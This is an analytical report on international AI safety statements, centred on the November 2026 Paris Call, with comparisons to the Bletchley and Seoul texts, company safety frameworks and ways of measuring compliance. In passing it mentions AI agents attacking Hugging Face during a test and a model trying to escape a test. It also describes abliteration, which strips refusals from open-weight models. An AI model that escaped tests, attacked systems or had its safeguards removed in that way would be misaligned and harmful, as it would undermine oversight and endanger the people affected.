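Macron chaired the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) took its list of participants from a French presidency communiqué. They included leaders of eight other countries, Scott Bessent, executives from seven companies, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The list includes nobody from the EU.

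The full text, printed in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is more than three times as long as the Call for Control and much more specific about harm. The signatories want to focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

The text uses the word "dangerous", which the negotiators at Bletchley had left out, and refers directly to loss of control, for which they had used a roundabout phrase. "Dangerous" describes what people do with a model, which a company may find easier to accept than a sentence calling its product dangerous. The word "catastrophic" does not appear, and the closest phrases are "large-scale damages", "cascading systemic risks" and "serious harm".

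Where a risk appears in a statement matters as much as the words used to describe it. At Bletchley, governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields that worried them. The Paris Call names the dangers in a sentence about what a common framework for testing models should cover, so an evaluator can turn them into a work plan.

| Subject | Who promises | Operative words | What is missing |
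|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | A date |
| Test results | All signatories | "agree to publish" those that are "non-sensitive" | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Standards, where no authority has set any |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | A promise to change any law |
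| Known risks of models | Developers | "commit to disclose" | How much detail, and when |
| Shutdown | Developers | "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" | When to use them |
| Incident reports | All signatories | "recognize the value" of better arrangements | A deadline and a list of incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" confidential channels | A date |

The commitment on outside evaluation has the most qualifiers. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently lets no outsider test its models could claim to be following its existing practice. This wording is hard to reconcile with another sentence, in which all the signatories commit without qualification to comply with safety standards under "credible, competent and independent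 third-party evaluation".

The promise of strict compliance is weaker than it sounds because it covers only standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so OpenAI and Anthropic have few such standards to meet at home. In the EU, the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it is not a national authority. Most readers would probably count the Commission as one anyway, but deleting "national" would have removed the doubt.

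On accountability, governments "recognize the need" for laws to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, which they say would give companies legal certainty. ABC Color reported that policymakers had committed to clarifying these responsibilities, but recognizing a need is weaker than committing to meet it. A victim of such damage could not show that any government had broken a promise.

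The passage on incidents starts firmly, with all sides "committed" to information sharing, reporting and early warning. The wording then weakens, and the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". By comparison, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

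The passage has one advantage over laws that apply only after an injury, because it includes "precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover a model that tried and failed to escape from a test. Safety investigators learn a lot from such near misses, and companies have little reason to publicise them.

The shutdown commitment is the developers' most concrete promise. It applies "during training and internal use" as well as after release, which matters because OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. But the developers promise only to have a shutdown mechanism. They did not agree on what would trigger its use, and Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out that the text gives no international authority the power to order a halt.

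The commitment is also limited to operations "within their control", so it does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Users can alter these copies, for example through abliteration, which edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers "acknowledge" this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models, but they do not commit to any particular measure. The signatories include Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both distribute open-weight models.

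The only promise governments make on their own in the text is to offer secure channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The promise is useful, and a reader can check in a year whether Canada or Norway has set up such a channel.

### Differing official versions

Governments published slightly different versions of the Paris Call. In the version from the Prime Minister of Canada, the participants see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "and verification" to that list.

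The pages' time stamps suggest that the Canadian page went up about an hour before the French one. Canada may have published a slightly earlier draft, but officials also updated the page that evening without adding the word. Nothing published so far explains the difference, and the missing word does not show that Canada opposes verification. By signing the Call for Control, its prime minister, Mark Carney, had already asked for an institution able to "enable verification".

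The word "verification" makes little difference to what anyone has to do. It appears once, in a sentence about areas of consensus, and none of the commitments that follow depends on it. The Canadian text also includes the promise of independent third-party evaluation. The discrepancy matters more for future negotiations, because if one negotiator wants to reuse "verification" as agreed language, another can point to an official text without it.

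The lists of signatories differ more seriously.

| | Canadian page, 9 November | Dutch page, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Ten | Nine, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | Four organisations | None listed |

The Dutch ministry may have mistakenly listed the leaders who took part in the meeting as signatories. The nine countries on its list are exactly those whose heads of state or government took part, according to ABC Color. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes Burnham's part in the discussion but does not mention a signature. The Call was open to new signatories, so three governments could have joined overnight, but Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), from the evening of 10 November,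 still lists six countries.

Six therefore seems the safer figure. If the Dutch list is right, the Paris Call is the first of the main texts since 2023 on which Britain and the United States took different positions.

Hosts can easily prevent this sort of confusion by naming one web page as the authentic text, asking the other governments to link to it instead of pasting their own copies, and putting a date beside each signature.

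### Objections to the two calls

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc's article also points to the absence of shared risk limits, the levels of danger at which a developer has to stop. Without a common limit, two companies could both keep their promises, running the same test on equally dangerous models and publishing the results in the same format, and still make opposite decisions about release.

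Supporters of the Paris Call can answer that a shared evaluation framework should come first, because limits need a common way of measuring risk. The ministers in Seoul planned to agree on thresholds before they had one, and they missed their deadline. But the Paris Call contains no plan to set limits later, which makes this answer less convincing.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the United States, China, Google and Meta. Diario Huarpe reports that researchers want to examine models in depth, but companies say too much openness would expose weaknesses and sensitive data. For now, it says, developers remain in charge of checking the models.

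Diario Huarpe also compares the planned incident reporting to an aircraft's black box, with records of a model's instructions, tools and intermediate decisions. The signatories did not promise to keep such records. That promise would be a good addition, because investigators depend on the developer's logs when an agent misbehaves, and a prompt report is much less useful if the logs are incomplete.

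AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on automated decision-making, wants governments to enforce existing law first. The argument is strongest in Europe, where officials already have the AI Act and its code of practice. A government that signs new declarations while leaving its regulator understaffed has its priorities wrong.

Many of the countries that signed the Call for Control have no law on frontier models to enforce, and an attack by an AI agent can cross several borders in minutes. The Paris Call also gives existing law a role, since its promise of strict compliance is empty unless national authorities set standards to comply with. Governments can therefore enforce the law and negotiate a declaration at the same time, as long as the same few officials don't have to do both.

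Neither call names recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Civil society groups published a statement on the subject on 24 September 2026, three days after the Call for Control. The Call for Control warns only that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". The Paris Call comes closer because it covers "growing autonomy" and the internal use of models, which is where a company would first let AI improve itself. Burnham named the process in December, calling it "a dangerous tipping point".

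### When companies sign beside governments

The Paris Call is unusual because companies put their names to the same text as governments and accepted particular duties in it. ABC Color reported the French presidency's claim that the Call brought together company commitments for the first time. That is true only in this narrow sense, because developers had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, which the Paris Call mentions, and the British chair's statement at Bletchley had named ten developers alongside governments.

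Having companies sign a statement has some practical advantages. A developer can start building a shutdown mechanism the week it promises one, whereas a government that promises a law on such mechanisms may take years to pass it. The Call also covers two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed even though the United States did not. This only works while the US government doesn't object. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models on the government's orders, and it would presumably also obey an order not to share test results with foreign officials.

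A company's promise can also have legal effects that a government's political promise lacks. US law forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has enforced it against companies that broke public promises about privacy. No one has tested whether a regulator or court would treat a line in the Paris Call the same way, and the repeated phrase "as appropriate" would help a company argue that it had not broken its promise.

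Companies that sign a statement also have a say in its wording. The Paris Call contains several phrases that suit them, such as "existing practices and arrangements" and "legal certainty for their economic development". The published record doesn't show who proposed these phrases, and governments may have wanted them too. Drafters should still expect such wording when the companies that must carry out a commitment also help negotiate it.

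A mixed list of signatories also makes it hard to interpret a commitment that begins with "we". "We commit to ensure strict compliance" makes sense for a government, which can supervise companies, and for a developer, which can obey. It makes little sense for Ifri, a French research institute that supported the declaration but has no frontier model and no power over those that have one. If a developer ignores a standard, it is unclear from the sentence whether only the developer has broken the promise or the supervising government has too.

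The Paris drafters avoided this problem in the passages that begin with "Policy makers" or "Developers of frontier models". Future drafters could do the same throughout and never use "we" in a sentence that contains a commitment.

Competition is a harder problem. A developer that reports its near misses may embarrass itself in front of customers, while Google and Meta, which did not sign, can keep quiet about theirs. If the disadvantage is small, companies may accept it in return for a reputation for safety. If a commitment meant delaying an important model for months, the signatories would face great pressure to interpret "as appropriate" loosely. Governments can remove that pressure by making the same duty compulsory for every developer in their market, but neither call commits them to do this.

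## Judging whether a statement changed anything

Readers can judge a statement partly by its wording, since nobody can break a promise with neither a named actor nor a deadline. They also need to find out what governments and companies did afterwards, and whether they would have done it without the statement.

### Six questions for any text

A reader can put these questions to any statement on AI risk and give it one point for each yes:

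- Does it name the harm, with a word for how grave the harm could be?
- Does it name at least one way in which AI could cause that harm?
- Does it say who must act, by giving an identifiable group a task or responsibility?
- Does it use a committing verb, such as "resolve" or "will", for something the signatories themselves will do about risk?
- Does it set a date for work on the danger, and not just for the next meeting?
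- Does it provide a check, by giving someone other than the promiser the job of finding out whether the promise is kept?

The table applies them to four texts. It quotes the versions published by the UK government, the AI Seoul Summit and the President of the Republic of Finland. The Paris phrases come from the draft Transformer obtained, and they remained in the final statement.

| Question | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | Call for Control, 2026 |
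|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 1: "severe risks" | 0: "risks of AI to information integrity" | 1: "serious risks to safety and security" |
| Causes | 1: "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" | 1: "evade human oversight" | 0: none for severe harm | 1: "exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access" |
| Who must act | 1: "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" | 1: "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" | 0: "we", meaning governments, companies and others together | 1: "Companies to develop transparent safety protocols" |
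| Committing verb | 1: "we resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | 1: "We resolve to work together" on reports about AI risk | 1: "We will keep addressing the risks" | 0: "call for" |
| Date | 0: "meeting again in 2024" | 1: "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France" | 0: a list of coming conferences | 0: none |
| Check | 0: developers' own "transparency and accountability" | 0: "credible external evaluations", but of models | 0: none | 0: "explore creating" a body to "enable verification" |
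| Total | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The questions and scores are this report's own, and another reader could reasonably score some cells differently. A lenient scorer might give Bletchley and Paris a point for mentioning later meetings, and Seoul and the Call a point for supporting outside evaluation of models. The totals would then be 5, 6, 2 and 4, in the same order.

The scores measure only wording. A committing verb earns a point whether the signatories promise to control a dangerous technology or to keep discussing misinformation. The scores also can't predict what governments will do. The Seoul ministers' statement has the highest total, but the ministers missed the deadline that earned it a point for including a date.

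They also hoped that scientists would publish a full report on AI safety before the same summit opened, and the report came out on time, in January 2025. It had a chair, paid staff and a list of contributors, but no one in particular was responsible for writing the thresholds.

### The International AI Safety Report

The report grew out of the expert panel that Britain proposed alongside its draft in October 2023. According to Milligan and Deutsch, each country at the summit would nominate a member, and the panel would summarise existing research without doing its own. The governments at Bletchley did not mention the plan in their declaration and resolved only to support a network of scientific research. But in a letter published by UK Parliament, British ministers listed a "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, among the summit's results.

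Bengio's team published an interim version for the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that by October 2025 they had issued an update, arguing that AI was moving too fast for an annual report. The second full edition, published on 3 February 2026, is about 220 pages long.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) handles disagreement very differently from a statement negotiated by sherpas. It says that its independent writing team had full discretion over the content. The experts whom governments nominated gave only technical feedback, so no government could put a sentence in brackets. By contrast, governments approve the summaries for policymakers from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, line by line.

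Where the evidence is divided, the International AI Safety Report sets out the range of possibilities. For example, it says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration. The report separates documented harms from those that are uncertain but could be severe. It says officials face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. It does not recommend a policy.

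The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A ministry can therefore nominate an expert without conceding anything, which probably helps keep rival governments involved. But nobody can later quote the findings to a minister as something she accepted.

The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated experts, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries are Mexico, New Zealand and all those that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including China, except the United States. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the 2024 interim report.

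India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword that commends "dangerous capability thresholds" as a practical way to reduce failures. Less than three weeks later, his government published a summit declaration that does not contain the word "risk".

The 2023 declaration influenced the report. Bengio and colleagues quote its passage on frontier risks to explain why the 2026 edition concentrates on those risks and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered. They hoped to complement the UN's scientific panel, which has a wider remit. The division of work has since become less clear, because the UN panel released its own brief on loss of human control in September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

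### The institutes and their changing names

Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* lists three initial functions for Britain's AI Safety Institute: testing advanced systems, doing basic research on safety and passing information between governments and other bodies. The Bletchley Declaration had little to do with the institute's creation. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, before governments had adopted the declaration, and Kamala Harris, speaking in London, announced an American counterpart on the day they adopted it.

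The network that connects such institutes can more plausibly be credited to the summits. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders representing ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety, citing the Bletchley meeting as their starting point. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Kenya had joined by then, but Germany and Italy, which had supported the Seoul statement, were not initial members. The members presented the results of their first joint test of a model, run partly to check whether different laboratories would get the same answers.

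In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and ministers said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but its tasks now include assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In December the network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

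The word "safety" had disappeared from all three names in ten months. A government that wants no international regulator can belong to a network for measurement more comfortably than to one for safety, so the new name may have helped keep the United States in the network. Testing continued, and Britain's institute produced its strongest findings on cyberattacks after it changed its name. But the purpose that governments state in public has narrowed, and a drafter who wants the network to take on a task, such as proposing thresholds, can no longer assume that all its members see that task as part of the network's role.

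### The companies' promises in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced that they included firms from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, and four more companies joined later. The companies promised to assess their models' risks, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining both by the Paris summit. Their strongest commitment, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

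By May 2025, three months after the deadline, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The number was still 12 at the end of the year.

| Record at the end of 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published one afterwards | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
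| Had not published one | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The Seoul commitments cannot have caused the first three frameworks, because the commitments drew on them, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes. The nine later frameworks are better evidence of an effect, especially because of their timing. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all released theirs in the first half of February 2025, around the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. It is hard to explain why six companies on two continents would have finished in the same fortnight without the deadline.

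Publishing a safety framework is easier than writing a strong one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve considerably by adopting practices already in use elsewhere.

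The detailed findings are more useful to a drafter than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it will accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" that the company does not define in measurable terms. The ministers in Seoul had not defined "severe" that way either. Most companies also qualify drastic steps, such as pausing development, with "as appropriate" or "may consider", and it isn't clear who inside the company makes the final decision.

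These scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues judged documents, so a careful company with a short framework might score lower than a careless one with a long framework. The scoring criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the paper, and an industry a few years old will naturally compare poorly with aviation. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reached a similar view when it assessed companies' wider safety practices in July 2025. Its highest grade was a C+, given to Anthropic.

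Some companies have weakened their original promises. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had the highest score in December, dropped one of its firmest commitments, a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, and that promise makes no exception for competition.

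It is unclear how often this happens. Stelling and colleagues found several cases and complained that companies rarely explain their revisions, so outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. According to a caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article from the autumn of 2026, nine of the 12 leading companies had set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure. The caption does not list the nine or give a source for the count, and no known independent assessment of 2026 confirms the figure.

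It is also often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* argues for hiring outside reviewers to check, which only Anthropic and G42 had promised to do at the time. California has gone further and can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Fines may be very hard to impose if a framework often uses vague wording such as "as appropriate".

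### Do governments keep summit promises?

Political scientists have spent decades studying this question for the G7 and the G20. The G7 Research Group in Toronto picks some of the commitments from each summit. Before the next summit, it checks what every member has done about them. A member gets +1 for keeping a commitment fully or almost fully, 0 for partial progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The researchers average the scores and convert them to a percentage by adding one and dividing by two.

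On that scale, G7 members score roughly 75% for keeping their promises and G20 members about 70%. These percentages sound better than they should because the conversion gives half credit for unfinished work. If all seven G7 members start work on a promise and none finishes, each gets 0 and the group scores 50%. An average of 75% could mean that half the members kept a promise and the other half only began work on it.

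*Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), an older study by George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, gave a much lower figure. It measured whether the economic results that leaders had promised, such as lower inflation, came about. The average score was about 0.31, where 1 meant complete success. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. A government can easily pass a measure against inflation, which would get it a good score from Toronto, and still fail to bring inflation down.

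A government's score on the Seoul promise on thresholds depends heavily on whether partial progress counts. Suppose a government sent its scientists to two workshops on thresholds before the Paris summit. The Toronto method would probably score this as 0, which means partial progress and converts to 50%. Judged by results, the government would get no credit, because no threshold existed when the leaders met.

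George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that governments often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than the governments would have done anyway. A high compliance score may therefore show only that the drafters chose easy promises. For example, a government that keeps nine promises to hold a meeting scores higher than one that keeps one of two promises to restrain its own companies.

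The Toronto scores also have no comparison case. To know whether a promise changed anything, we would need to know what the same government did about similar problems on which it had promised nothing. Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) tried a similar test for a treaty obligation. Earlier research had found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments were more likely to obey it. Von Stein found that much of the difference arose because countries already inclined to obey the rule were the most likely to accept it.

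The companies' record has the same problem. All 12 companies that published a framework had made the Seoul commitments, but this may be because the companies willing to publish were also the ones willing to sign. That was plainly true of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### The case that statements delay law

Some critics think these statements do harm because they let governments appear to act. Matthias Spielkamp, the head of AlgorithmWatch, argued after the Call for Control that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thinks people are losing control of the companies, not the technology, and that enforcing existing law, with the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions, would soon end their recklessness.

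A related criticism is that the talks are futile without the two leading powers. Kommersant reported in November 2026 that a project called AI100 believes rules against AI's risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. The newspaper declared in its headline that the cycle of safety talks had brought no progress.

Governments do risk little by signing statements. India signed one that used the word "catastrophic" and later one that did not mention risk, with no apparent penalty. There is less evidence that statements delay legislation. The EU reached agreement on its AI Act five weeks after the Bletchley summit, and California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025, between the Paris and New Delhi summits. Britain fits the critics' claim better, since it hosted the first summit, promised a bill and has not produced one. But ministers have had other reasons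 to hesitate, including their wish to attract AI companies, and no published evidence shows that they postponed the bill because they already had a declaration.

Supporters answer that a statement gives people something to hold governments to, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Transformer could accuse the Paris drafters of abandoning the work on thresholds because the ministers in Seoul had written down a deadline. Researchers could count the eight companies without a framework because all eight had promised one. An embarrassed government may still do nothing, and none of the ministers has faced any visible consequence for missing the deadline.

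Agreed language spreads quickly too. On the day the Call for Control was launched, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it and used almost the same words to urge member states to explore creating an international institution. His statement gives the idea a place in UN discussions but does not create the institution.

Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect treaties, but that coordination "can be informal" and summits help it along. He also thinks governments will eventually want an agreement for selfish reasons, because each will want the others to follow rules, as happened with nuclear weapons.

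The supporters' strongest example is the safety framework, which began as a voluntary company policy in 2023, became an international promise in Seoul, and is now a legal duty in California and part of the EU's code of practice. But the summit may deserve less credit than this sequence suggests. A California senator introduced a bill requiring written safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The governor vetoed that bill, and a 2025 law replaced it. At most, the summit made an idea that California was already considering look more normal.

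### Separating an effect from a coincidence

No one can know what would have happened without the 2023 Bletchley summit, but several kinds of evidence would help. Timing is the easiest to find. If governments or companies act just before a deadline in a statement, as the six companies did in February 2025, the deadline probably contributed. If they had announced the same step before the statement, as Britain did with its institute, the statement did not cause it.

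Documents are stronger evidence. A budget request that cites a declaration, or minutes in which officials argue that they must act because ministers signed it, would show that the declaration affected discussions inside a government. Britain normally releases such papers after 20 years, so historians may be able to read the Bletchley files in the 2040s. Until then, members of parliament can ask ministers which decisions relied on the declaration, and journalists can request documents under freedom of information laws.

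The third kind is a comparison between similar governments, only some of which signed. The Paris Call of November 2026, which promises secure channels for whistleblowers, could be tested this way. Canada signed it, but Australia does not appear on the published lists. If Canada has such a channel by the end of 2027 and Australia has none, the promise may have mattered. EU members would make a poorer test, because EU law already requires them to protect whistleblowers.

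The comparison would not solve von Stein's problem, since Canada may have signed because it was already planning a channel. A researcher would need to know what Canadian officials intended before 9 November 2026. Governments could easily settle this by publishing a page, on the day they sign, that lists what they already planned to do under each commitment and what they will now do in addition, even if that is nothing.
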